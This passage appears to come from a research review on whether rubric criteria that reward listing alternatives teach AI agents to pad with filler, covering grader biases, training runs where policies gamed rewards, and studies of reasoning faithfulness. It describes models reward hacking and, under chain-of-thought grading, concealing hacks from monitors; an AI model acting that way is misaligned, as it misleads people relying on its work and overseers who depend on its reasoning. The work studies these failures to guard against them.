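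In another part of the study, people and 15 language models chose among all four options. People had written the added alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 had written them for the other 143. The language models chose an added alternative 82.0% of the time when GPT-5 had written it and 41.0% of the time when a person had. People chose one at nearly the same rate in both cases (62.2% and 60.4%). The two sets contained different dilemmas, so the comparison cannot prove that models favour alternatives written by a model. However, if GPT-5's set had contained better alternatives, people would probably have chosen them more often too. If models do favour such alternatives, a grader used in training might score the policy's options higher than a manager would, because the policy and the grader are usually both language models.

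None of these alternatives was padding. The researchers had removed GPT-5's infeasible suggestions before the choice task, and no author had a reason to list more options than the two requested. A definite limit, such as ten minutes of downtime, would also make infeasible options easier to reject, but moral dilemmas seldom have one.

### Reasoning, warnings and second looks

Judges that reason before giving a verdict often do better. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had one model lengthen the worse answer in each pair, then tested a small judge, Qwen3 4B, with its thinking mode off and on. Thinking raised the judge's consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%. On the hardest chat comparisons, where the differences between answers are subtle, consistency rose from 59.5% to 71.9%, so padding could still work fairly often.

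Zhou and colleagues also found reasoning judges more robust overall, but not on every bias. o4-mini lost 30.5% of its correct verdicts to length bias, while Kimi K2, which they did not class as a reasoning model, lost 13.0%. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek judges and found that reasoning models resisted false claims about majority opinion better than other models on factual questions, but not on questions of preference. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps when the judge has something definite to check, such as whether a day-long copy fits within the ten-minute limit.

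Developers can also warn a judge about a bias, or have it review its own verdict. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using 500 examples of each bias. In the length test, which used mathematics problems, the warning made little difference, but reviewing the verdict helped all three judges, particularly the weakest.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning about length | Second look for length bias |
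|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

The second look worked best when the prompt named the bias. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked its verdict for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on length was 94.8%, barely above the 94.0% without a second look. Warnings worked better than the second look against invented academic citations, raising Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, while the second look raised it to 65.6%. But warnings slightly lowered all three judges' accuracy on impressive formatting. A developer who wants a judge to resist filler options should therefore probably describe filler in the prompt and test the result, since a method that reduces one bias may not reduce another.

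Retraining the judge has larger effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on examples in which the vague answer was the worse one, which reduced the models' disagreement with people about vagueness by 22.8 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of many biases, and the share of correct verdicts it lost to bias fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those examples reduced that share only to 20.7%.

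This training risks overcorrection. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 71.8% of the original pairs and 61.4% of the edited ones before training, and on 72.1% and 77.4% afterwards. The misleading features now helped it find the better answer, possibly because it had learned to count them against an answer. The well-formatted answer was also always wrong in Yin and colleagues' formatting test, so a judge that penalized all formatting would have scored perfectly. Such a judge might mark down a memo for describing dual writing in the detail it needs.

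### Which judges are current, and what a policy would do

Most of these judges are out of date. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.3 all have successors, as do Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two of the newest judges covered here. Results for these two suggest that strong models now resist plain wordiness fairly well, at least when one answer is clearly wrong. Gemma 4's 76.4% shows that a recent model can still be easy to mislead. Small graders remain relevant because training needs so many grades. Checking 16 answers to one question against 20 criteria, one at a time, takes 320 grader calls, which gives developers a strong reason to choose a cheap grader.

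Developers can run this kind of test on the grader they intend to use. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) offers a template with 500 pairs in which one answer contains padding. Its judges include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for comparison. The prompt for every judge includes an instruction to ignore length, so the test measures the bias that remains despite that instruction. Developers whose own grading prompt lacks this instruction should leave it out of the test.

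Even a test of the right grader cannot show whether a policy in training would learn to exploit the bias, because the researchers add the padding themselves. The size of the bias indicates how far padding would raise a score, but not how soon a policy would start to pad. A bias found when graders compare two whole answers may also have no effect when a grader checks a narrow criterion, such as whether the memo explains how dual writing could fail.

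An average over fixed examples can also make a grader look safer than it is. If a grader rejects 94% of padded memos, training reinforces the padding in the other 6%, and after many rounds the policy may produce mostly the kind that this grader misses. Measuring how far this goes requires training runs, and in the runs researchers have done, stronger graders did not stop policies from gaming their rubrics.

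## Training experiments in which listing more earned more

The clearest evidence that training can teach a policy to pad comes from an experiment that had no language model as a grader.

### Chemistry agents that called every tool

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One question asks for a compound's identifier in a public database and then its molecular weight, which takes two calls. Every question comes with a reference list of the calls it needs, 3.15 on average, so a simple program can compute the reward by comparing the model's calls with the list.

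One version of the reward measured only recall. Another used the F1 score, so calls to tools outside the reference list lowered the reward. The researchers trained the same starting model for 100 steps with each reward. Precision in the table is the share of the agent's calls that used a tool from the reference list.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Calls per question | Attempts that ran out of calls without an answer |
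|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.09% | 86.17% | not reported | not reported |
| Recall reward | 19.70% | 98.25% | 18.33 | 97.0% |
| F1 reward | 94.33% | 89.98% | 3.06 | 0.0% |

With the recall reward, the agent made nearly every call it needed and about 15 that it did not. Half of its calls went to a tool it had already used on the same question, though not always with the same inputs. The average of 18.33 calls is above the stated limit of 16, and Dariani and colleagues do not explain the difference. The F1 reward, which penalizes extra calls, brought the average back to about three but lowered recall by eight points. It also raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B, which made too many calls even before training, from 36.70% to 95.31%.

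The experiment isolates the incentive well. A program assigned the credit, so the agent could not earn it by persuading a grader. Neither reward scored the final answer, so the agent trained on recall lost no reward by failing to give one. An agent writing a memo would usually have other criteria to meet, and its padded memo would probably still contain a recommendation. The chemistry reward also relies on a complete list of correct calls, and developers seldom have such a list of the serious alternatives to a decision.

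### Critiques that repeated themselves

An F1 reward removed the padding in chemistry, but not in a task where a language model had to judge what counted as a match. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise two answers and then pick the better one. A model can easily pick the right answer for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same criticisms as human reviewers, and used a second language model to compare the two sets.

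The researchers first scored the comparison by recall. The model in training learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its reward but worsened its benchmark results. An earlier check on fixed examples had not revealed this problem. In that check, a version of the recall score agreed with human labels of 49 critiques as sound or flawed 94% of the time, the best result of any method tested. Those critiques came from models that had not been trained to score well on recall, and the measure stopped working once a model was trained to do so.

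The researchers then switched to F1. Late in long training runs, the model began writing the same critique over and over. Its responses became very long, and its critique score kept rising while its choices got worse. In response, Wang and colleagues told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for either episode, so the reports show that the padding happened but not how severe it was or how completely the instruction stopped it.

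They also do not explain why repetition raised the reward under F1, but an invented example shows how it may have happened. Suppose the human reviewer made two criticisms, and the model writes four, one of which matches. Its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.33. If it repeats the matching criticism five more times and the comparing model counts every copy as correct, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57, which is above the 0.5 that the researchers required before they gave any critique reward. The chemistry program counted repeated calls as errors, so repetition could only lower the score. A memo that described dual writing six times in different words could raise its score in the same way as the critiques if its grader failed to recognise the copies.

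### Emotion words and search intents

In two other projects, the models padded their answers by hedging, which means listing several possibilities so that one might match. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video clip and list the emotions a person shows. The scoring method groups synonyms together, so "joyful" counts as a match for "happy" in the reference list. A redundant synonym therefore isn't penalized, and any further word might match something on the list. The model learned to give long lists full of redundant emotion words.

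The researchers tried three penalties that multiply the reward by a fraction when the model's list is longer than the reference list. If the reference list has three words and the model gives nine, the strictest penalty leaves a seventh of the reward, the middle one leaves a third and the mildest leaves half. All three stopped the overlong lists, but the strictest also made the reward deteriorate. The model scored 68.39 on the benchmark with no penalty, 68.05 with the mildest and 67.60 with the strictest.

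Training produced the long lists even though they were worth less than one point, probably because GRPO reinforces even a small advantage if it keeps recurring. Reducing the weight of an alternatives criterion may therefore do little to prevent padding.

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the second project, a 7-billion-parameter model at TikTok that rewrites search queries, using the video a person has just watched as a clue to what they want. The reward depends on the search engine's own relevance model and is higher when the rewritten query is a better match for videos that users clicked than for videos they ignored.

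During a pilot, the rewriter began adding clauses that named several possible intents. In a hypothetical example, a search for "jaguar" after a video about cars might become "jaguar car review, jaguar prices or jaguar the animal". Naming more intents raised the reward because the relevance model gives slightly higher scores for shared words, and the videos people clicked usually covered more intents than the ones they ignored. The model also processed only the first 30 tokens of each rewrite, so exceeding that limit carried no penalty.

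The reward kept improving while this went on. The engineers noticed the problem because they also tracked the average length of the rewrites and the share cut off at the limit. They added a small penalty that took about 3% of the reward from any rewrite that hit the limit. To test it, they trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty reduced the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share cut off from 82% to 38%. All three relevance measures also improved, so the extra clauses had not been helping the search engine.

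A length penalty worked here partly because a good rewrite takes no more tokens than a hedged one, but a serious alternative may take far more tokens than a filler one.

### Training on a rubric with a weak or a strong grader

An alternatives criterion would normally be part of a rubric, and in May 2026 Mahmoud and colleagues published measurements of what happens when a policy trains on rubrics for a long time. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric, and used one of two graders for the reward. They compared both graders with a panel of stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

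Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had just begun to pass according to its training grader and counted how many of these passes all three judges rejected. For example, if the policy newly passed 100 equally weighted criteria and all three judges rejected 39 of those passes, the exploitation rate was 39%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
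| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak grader is better evidence of gaming than any single figure, because a grader that makes random mistakes will wrongly pass some criteria at every check even if the policy has learned nothing about those mistakes. The judges also make mistakes, and GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts about as well as the three judges did. Some of the 15–28% under the strong grader may therefore be ordinary disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the 15–28% as exploitation that a better grader reduces but does not eliminate.

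Larger models did no better. When the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions with the weak grader, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Results on HealthBench, an outside test, confirmed that the weak grader did harm. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. Its training reward kept rising during the decline, so a developer who watched only that reward would have had no reason to stop the run. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

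The researchers propose a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They show the policy the rubric and let it write answers, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criteria the policy had learned to game.

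The researchers had language models sort 53,447 wrongly passed criteria by the kind of grading mistake the policies were exploiting. The largest category, at 33%, was the "missing conjunct", in which a criterion has two requirements and the grader checks only one. For example, if a criterion required a memo to name three alternatives and explain why each is worse, the grader would give credit for the names alone. Another 21% were "topical alignment", in which the grader accepts anything on the right subject. "Faster reports" could pass this way because it concerns the database.

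Only about 3% of cases were "incomplete enumeration", in which the grader accepts fewer items than the criterion requires. Padding does not depend on this mistake, since memo B contains more than enough entries. Both graders made nearly the same mix of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. A stronger grader would therefore probably make the same kinds of mistakes, but less often.

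### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model on 500 questions. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without them.

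| Quality, rated without a rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. They covered more of what mattered, and the rubrics mainly rewarded that coverage.

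The judges' instructions explain part of this reversal. The prompt for judging without a rubric told them to mark down padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Experiments on judges' preference for long answers suggest that a judge without these instructions might have penalized length less. The instructions do not explain all of the reversal, because the trained model's answers also contained more false claims. No human readers compared the answers, and each training setup was run only once.

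The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. They came from RubricHub, where criteria that require something to be present carry about nine tenths of the weight. After training, the policy met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out, down from 51.6%.

One group of criteria, carrying 17.9% of the weight, closely resembles "considers at least three alternatives" because it requires the answer to list items, such as at least three symptoms of a disease. The share of these criteria that the policy met rose from 28.0% to 46.1%. It rose less for criteria requiring a particular fact, from 21.1% to 33.7%, and most for those requiring a safety disclaimer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The fixed-price argument predicts this order, because a stock disclaimer is easier to add than a specific fact. But some of the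 improvement on lists must be real, since a model that names three correct symptoms has done what the criterion required.

When the policy met more of the presence criteria on a question, its answer usually contained more claims. The proportion of false claims hardly changed, so the number of false claims usually rose too. Filler alternatives in a memo could also add false claims if each comes with a sentence or two about its cost or feasibility, which somebody then has to check.

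These are correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second policy on rubrics with more criteria about what to avoid, so they cannot say how much of the damage the imbalance caused. Overall quality fell less when the training grader was stronger. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best of these four runs, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model only 37.6% of the time.

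### A diversity reward that did not lead to padding

Rewarding variety does not always produce excess. In *DPEPO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks, such as putting a pencil on a desk, and on simple science experiments. Their agent can act in up to four copies of the same simulated room at once, for instance by searching a different drawer in each. Part of the reward is for diversity in the agent's actions and in the situations where it takes them.

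Padding does not raise the reward, for two reasons. First, the reward averages over the copies the agent chooses to use and subtracts credit for repetition, so four different actions in four copies score no higher than one new action in one copy, and four identical actions score lower. Second, the diversity score only scales the credit or blame an attempt receives for succeeding or failing at the task, so variety alone earns nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that exploration remained stable while they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

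The agent had little room to pad. It could use at most four copies, and it failed if it explored so much that the record no longer fitted in the model's context. The diversity reward had only a small effect on success. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate fell from 98.6% to 96.4% on familiar household tasks and rose from 97.8% to 98.5% on unfamiliar ones.

When the researchers tested the trained agent with a prompt that stated the maximum number of copies, it tended to use them all. Without that prompt, it used fewer on average and succeeded more often. The researchers suggest that stating the limit biased the agent towards reaching it. A cap worded as "Consider up to five alternatives" might likewise produce five, even when fewer are worth considering.

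The agent also had to try each action and got a result from the simulation, whereas an agent writing a memo can name an option without trying it. Averaging the reward over options would stop their number from mattering, but the grader would still have to determine whether each option was serious.

### What carries over to alternatives

None of these experiments rewarded a policy for considering alternatives. The closest match is the list criteria in the medical rubrics, which have the same form as an alternatives criterion and are also scored alongside other criteria. But a grader probably finds filler harder to reject than a wrong symptom, because whether an option is serious depends on the facts of the case, while a symptom is either right or wrong for a disease. The chemistry experiment is less like writing a memo, but it gives the strongest causal evidence because the researchers changed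 only the reward.

The critique, emotion and search reports show that padding can arise under quite different rewards, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. In each case, a team noticed padding while building something else and described what it had to fix. Teams whose models never padded had no such problem to report.

The policies were also small. Those whose size is given above had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model, so these experiments do not show whether a frontier model would pad its alternatives. A more capable policy might pad less because it can find serious options easily, or it might write fillers that are harder to recognise. Results were similar at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so there is no sign that size alone solves the problem, but this comparison covers a narrow range of sizes and only one weak grader.

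Researchers could run a direct test by training one policy on a rubric that includes "considers at least three alternatives" and another on the same rubric without that line. Experts who did not know which policy wrote which memo could then count the serious options, fillers and strawmen in each. They could also check whether the recommendations improved, because an agent might learn to list three excellent alternatives and still choose what it would have chosen without them.

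## Whether the options a model writes down affect its decision

An agent that lists three excellent alternatives may have compared them before choosing, or it may have chosen first and written the list afterwards. The memo could be identical either way. Reasoning models write out a line of thought before they answer, which may show where the model chose the recommended plan over dual writing, or may only explain a choice it had already made. Researchers therefore test whether the answer changes when they alter the reasoning or cut it short. Their experiments cover mathematics, refusals and research forecasts, but not lists of options in a memo.

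### Steps that do not move the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning contributes to its answer. They stopped the model just after a step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability it assigned to the answer it had given after its complete reasoning. Then they changed the numbers in that step slightly and recorded the probability again. If the model relies on the step, the probability should shift.

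A single comparison could miss a step whose content also appears elsewhere in the reasoning. The researchers therefore make the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well. The first comparison shows whether the answer needs the step, and the second shows whether the step can lead to the answer with little support. Their True-Thinking Score averages the sizes of the two shifts:

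$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|p_1 - p_1'| + |p_0 - p_0'|\right)$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub>′ are the probabilities with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub>′ are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. Suppose a step raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.90 when the earlier steps are intact and from 0.10 to 0.30 when they are altered. Its score is half of 0.02 + 0.20, or 0.11. Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, an average shift of at most half a percentage point.

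On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Some of these steps looked like careful checking. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct self-check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

Decorative steps also turned out to be largely dispensable. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. After training on 300 examples shortened in this way, a 30-billion-parameter model used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but its own figures give a third.)

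The method suits mathematics because the steps contain quantities that researchers can alter. A sentence such as "Dual writing needs new application code" has no quantity to alter. Small numerical errors are also easy to correct, so a model might notice the error in a step and still reach the right answer, which would make the step seem to have no effect. More importantly, a step in a calculation is supposed to lead to the answer, whereas an alternative competes with it.

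For that reason, an option that has no effect on the choice is not proof of gaming. Suppose the agent examines dual writing fairly, finds that the new code would add weeks of work for little benefit, and rejects it. Deleting either that passage or the line about retyping the records would leave the recommendation unchanged. Changing a fact that ought to matter is more informative. For example, dual writing becomes much more attractive if the shop's application can already write to two databases. An agent that learns this and still recommends the same plan for the same reasons, without reconsidering dual writing, probably did not base its choice on the comparison.

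### Decisions that settle early

Deciding whether to refuse a request is more like making a recommendation than doing arithmetic is, because the model has to choose between two courses of action. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied how four open-weight reasoning models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, decide whether to comply with harmful and harmless requests. They generated eight chains of reasoning for each request, cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cutoff.

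Ri and colleagues measure disagreement among the eight responses as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that refuse. This is 0 when all eight agree, 0.44 when one dissents, and 1 when they split evenly. At the 20% cut, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, so more than half of the groups must have been unanimous. Disagreement fell further at later cuts. They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning.

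Agreement at each cut does not quite establish this, since all eight responses could comply at 20% and refuse at 100%. In a more direct test, three language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever the text swung from one side to the other, the researchers generated 100 responses from just before the swing and 100 from just after it. Only 15–34% of the reasoning traces contained a swing, depending on the model, and 71–92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three quarters of the swings occurred when at least 95% of the responses already fell on one side. An agent could likewise write "on the other hand, dual writing might be safer" after it has in effect made its choice.

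The exceptions show that written deliberation can affect a decision. When a swing had a significant effect, it moved the responses in the direction the text implied 87–98% of the time. Switching the reasoning off also changed the usual outcome for 3–30% of requests. But reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

An early decision may also be sound, since many requests are plainly harmful or harmless. Ri and colleagues cite research on other reasoning tasks in which early signs of the answer were much weaker on hard questions. An agent planning a database move has to work out downtime and costs that it can't know from the opening sentence, so its reasoning probably matters more. How much more is unknown, particularly for models larger than these.

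Ri and colleagues tried three published methods that insert safety reminders or pauses for reflection into a model's reasoning, but the added text did not make the models deliberate. With Olmo-3-7B-Think, the methods reduced compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to between 31% and 38%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to between 44% and 49%. The number of swings that affected the outcome fell by more than 60%. An instruction to think about alternatives could likewise make an agent more cautious, for example, without improving how it compares its options.

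### ForeSci and the step from evidence to choice

An agent can also gather relevant evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ForeSci* with 500 decisions about AI research. Depending on the task, the agent predicts which research direction will gain momentum, identifies a field's main bottleneck, ranks research options or chooses a suitable publication venue for a project. It sees only papers from before a cutoff date, and its answers are scored against what happened afterwards.

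Tian and colleagues give each decision two separate scores from 0 to 1. Traceability measures how well the earlier papers support the parts of the decision, and alignment measures how well the decision matches later developments. Three agent systems averaged 0.051 more on traceability than a simpler system that retrieves papers and answers. On alignment, they averaged only 0.022 more than a language model with no papers.

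For example, one agent had to rank five directions for research on visual world models, which simulate how a scene changes. It ranked evaluating these models in physical tasks last because the metrics and tools were immature, while the reference answer ranked it first because the lack of good evaluation was holding the field back. The agent had found the right gap but drawn the opposite conclusion from it, so it scored 0.892 on traceability and 0.200 on alignment.

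The venue tasks come closest to an alternatives criterion. They ask for one default venue and up to three alternatives, each with a condition under which it would be suitable. Among systems that used retrieved papers, 87.7% of answers had adequate evidence about the project's profile and 84.7% connected it adequately to the chosen venue, but only 24.3% had adequate evidence for the tradeoff between venues. The scoring does little to discourage weak alternatives, because a fifth of the alignment score is recall of the reference alternatives, which doesn't fall when a system adds wrong ones. However, the limit of three leaves little room for guessing.

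The researchers then added checks between gathering the evidence and making the decision. For a bottleneck, the agent had to separate the observed failure from its immediate mechanism and its underlying cause. For a ranking, it had to describe a feasible study for each candidate and compare the studies at the same scale. It could change its ranking only if the evidence supported the change. The table shows the results for 105 ranking tasks per agent. All the agents used the language model Qwen3-235B.

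| Agent | Rankings changed | Alignment before | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | 18 | 0.598 | 0.668 |
| ResearchAgent | 14 | 0.687 | 0.705 |
| CoI | 27 | 0.644 | 0.664 |

The checks left most of the rankings unchanged, as we should expect if many first choices were reasonable. Unchanged answers kept their old scores, so the 18 that ARIS revised must have gained about 0.41 on average. This is the best evidence here that a fair comparison of written options can improve a choice.

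Across all four kinds of task, alignment rose by 0.028 and the accuracy of the answers' claims by 0.051. Some of this may come from the additional work, because the researchers compared the checked answers with the originals, not with an equally long second attempt without the checks. Accuracy rose by 0.089 on bottleneck tasks, but that gain deserves particular caution because DeepSeek-v4-Pro both made the final judgment in the check and graded the claims afterwards. Alignment, which relies on text similarity instead of that model's verdicts, rose by only 0.005 on those tasks.

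### Ruling out the nearest rival

Tian and colleagues also coded features of the answers, and several resemble what a good alternatives criterion would reward. One, "closest-alternative discrimination", is scored from 0 to 2 and records whether an answer about a bottleneck distinguishes its proposed cause from a symptom or a competing explanation. Another records whether an answer about venues compares the alternatives on shared criteria.

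The researchers used these features to predict how persuasive an answer is, which does not establish that the features are signs of a good decision. Three annotators, who all had or were working towards doctorates, rated 1,200 answers from 1 to 7 according to how willing a sceptical reviewer would be to adopt the decision. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the average rating from the coded features. On tasks it had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings.

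Persuasive answers were hardly more likely to be right. Across 10,000 answers, the rank correlation between predicted persuasiveness and alignment was 0.089, and it was slightly negative within each of the four language models. The raters were told to give no credit for length, polish or confidence, so careless reading is not an obvious explanation.

These correlations are for persuasiveness as a whole, so ruling out the closest rival might still predict better decisions on its own. Alignment is also an imperfect standard because it depends partly on how things turned out, and a sound forecast can turn out wrong by chance. Still, a developer who rewards an agent for distinguishing its recommendation from the closest rival can expect more convincing memos but would have to test separately whether the recommendations improve.

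### When the reasoning is graded too

Since an agent can write its list after choosing, a developer may also want to grade the private reasoning, for instance by giving credit if the agent weighs dual writing before settling on a plan. Google has measured what training on the reasoning can do, as part of its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's approach to safety and security for that model.

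Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that letting the grader see the reasoning caused the decline.

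If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 by the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have thought the problem had more than halved.

Rewarding a model for considering alternatives would encourage it to add text to its reasoning instead of removing it, but could make the reasoning just as misleading. Suppose an agent writes "the rubric wants three options, so add something about backups" in its reasoning. If the grader reads this and withholds credit, training favours attempts that omit the remark or replace it with "compressing the backups deserves serious thought". The developer then loses a clear sign of padding, even though the memo itself may not change.

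The main argument for grading only the submitted justification is that the manager will act on the memo. A grader can check the memo's description of dual writing against the facts of the case, no matter when the agent wrote it. A comparison written after the choice can still be accurate and help the manager notice a mistake.

A model's reasoning may not stay candid even if it is left out of the grade. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues from an incentive analysis that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the grader never evaluates it. In GRPO, for example, a high score for the memo also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, including any excuses for padding. There is also some experimental evidence of indirect pressure. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that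 models trained with a common penalty for drifting from the starting model learned to hack their tasks while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve them. The penalty did not target admissions of hacking, but it normally applies to every token, including the reasoning.

The argument for reading a model's reasoning is that it sometimes reveals what the final output conceals. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, shows reasoning from a frontier model that researchers caught reward hacking when it was supposed to be fixing a code repository. Similarly, a model could present five filler alternatives neutrally in a memo while explaining in its reasoning that it included them for credit. How often this happens will depend on the model. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, according to a benchmark that did not exist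 when Google released the model.

A developer can score only the memo and still read samples of the reasoning, as long as nothing found there changes the reward for that attempt. If the samples show an agent adding options for credit, the developer can rewrite the criterion. Repeatedly discarding trained models whose reasoning looks bad would bring back some of the pressure to hide padding, because the remaining models could include ones that pad without mentioning it. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention padding, that is only weak evidence that the agent isn't doing it, because more than a third of the hacks at the end of Google's run went unmentioned in the reasoning.

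## How human organisations have met requirements to consider alternatives

People also write lists of options after they have chosen, or to make one choice look inevitable. For decades, governments and companies have required their staff to present alternatives, and historians, journalists and courts have described some of the results. These accounts show how people pad lists, and sometimes why, but not how often, because honest lists seldom make the news.

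### Policy papers with one real option

Presidents expect to choose among several options, but officials who want a particular policy can write the others so that the president will reject them. In *The Irony of Vietnam*, Gelb and Betts (1979) describe Vietnam War papers that placed one acceptable policy, often called Option B, between humiliating defeat and total war. In a foreword to a later edition, Fareed Zakaria recalls Henry Kissinger's remark that most national security memos offer a choice of nuclear war, total capitulation or the policy the author wants.

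The device also reduced conflict among officials. Option B contained something for every faction, so few of them could complain that the president had ignored their advice. But the resulting policy was often contradictory. Washington tried both to bomb more and to negotiate seriously, although the bombing prevented negotiations. According to Gelb and Betts, President Johnson even used George Ball, a senior diplomat who sincerely opposed escalation, as a devil's advocate to tone down his other advisers' recommendations and promote a middle option.

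Other Vietnam papers included no extreme options. Alexander's *The Design of Alternatives in Organizational Contexts* (1979) traced the lists of options through several reviews in the 1960s and found them short and repetitive. In November 1961 the Pentagon weighed four options, all of them escalations: more supplies and advisers, 8,000 to 10,000 troops, 25,000 to 40,000 troops, or any of these combined with a threat to bomb North Vietnam. Alexander mainly attributes this to officials' shared belief in the "domino theory", that if Vietnam fell to communism its neighbours would follow. They therefore dismissed withdrawal and neutrality before exploring them. An agent's assumptions can also rule out options early, so a poor list does not prove that a reward taught the agent to pad.

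During the 2009 review of American strategy in Afghanistan, the participants recognised the padding in their list of options and joked about it. The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *Obama's Wars* that in March they had three options: no more troops and perhaps fewer, 4,000 more trainers, or a full counterinsurgency with another 100,000 troops. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, told Bruce Riedel, who led the review, that this was "the classic Henry Kissinger model", with two ridiculous options and one in the middle. Riedel admitted it, and the group chose the trainers. Nobody had argued for 100,000 troops, but Vice President Biden sincerely favoured the smallest option, which Gates had counted as ridiculous, and asked to have his dissent noted. A grader would also have difficulty telling filler from a sincere proposal.

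In November the military gave President Obama four options for additional troops.

| Additional troops | Origin | Weakness as an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | Military planners | The officer presenting it said it was impossible, because the forces were not available |
| 40,000 | The commander in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal | None: this was the military's recommendation |
| 30,000–35,000 | Gates | The same plan with the decision on the last brigade postponed for a year |
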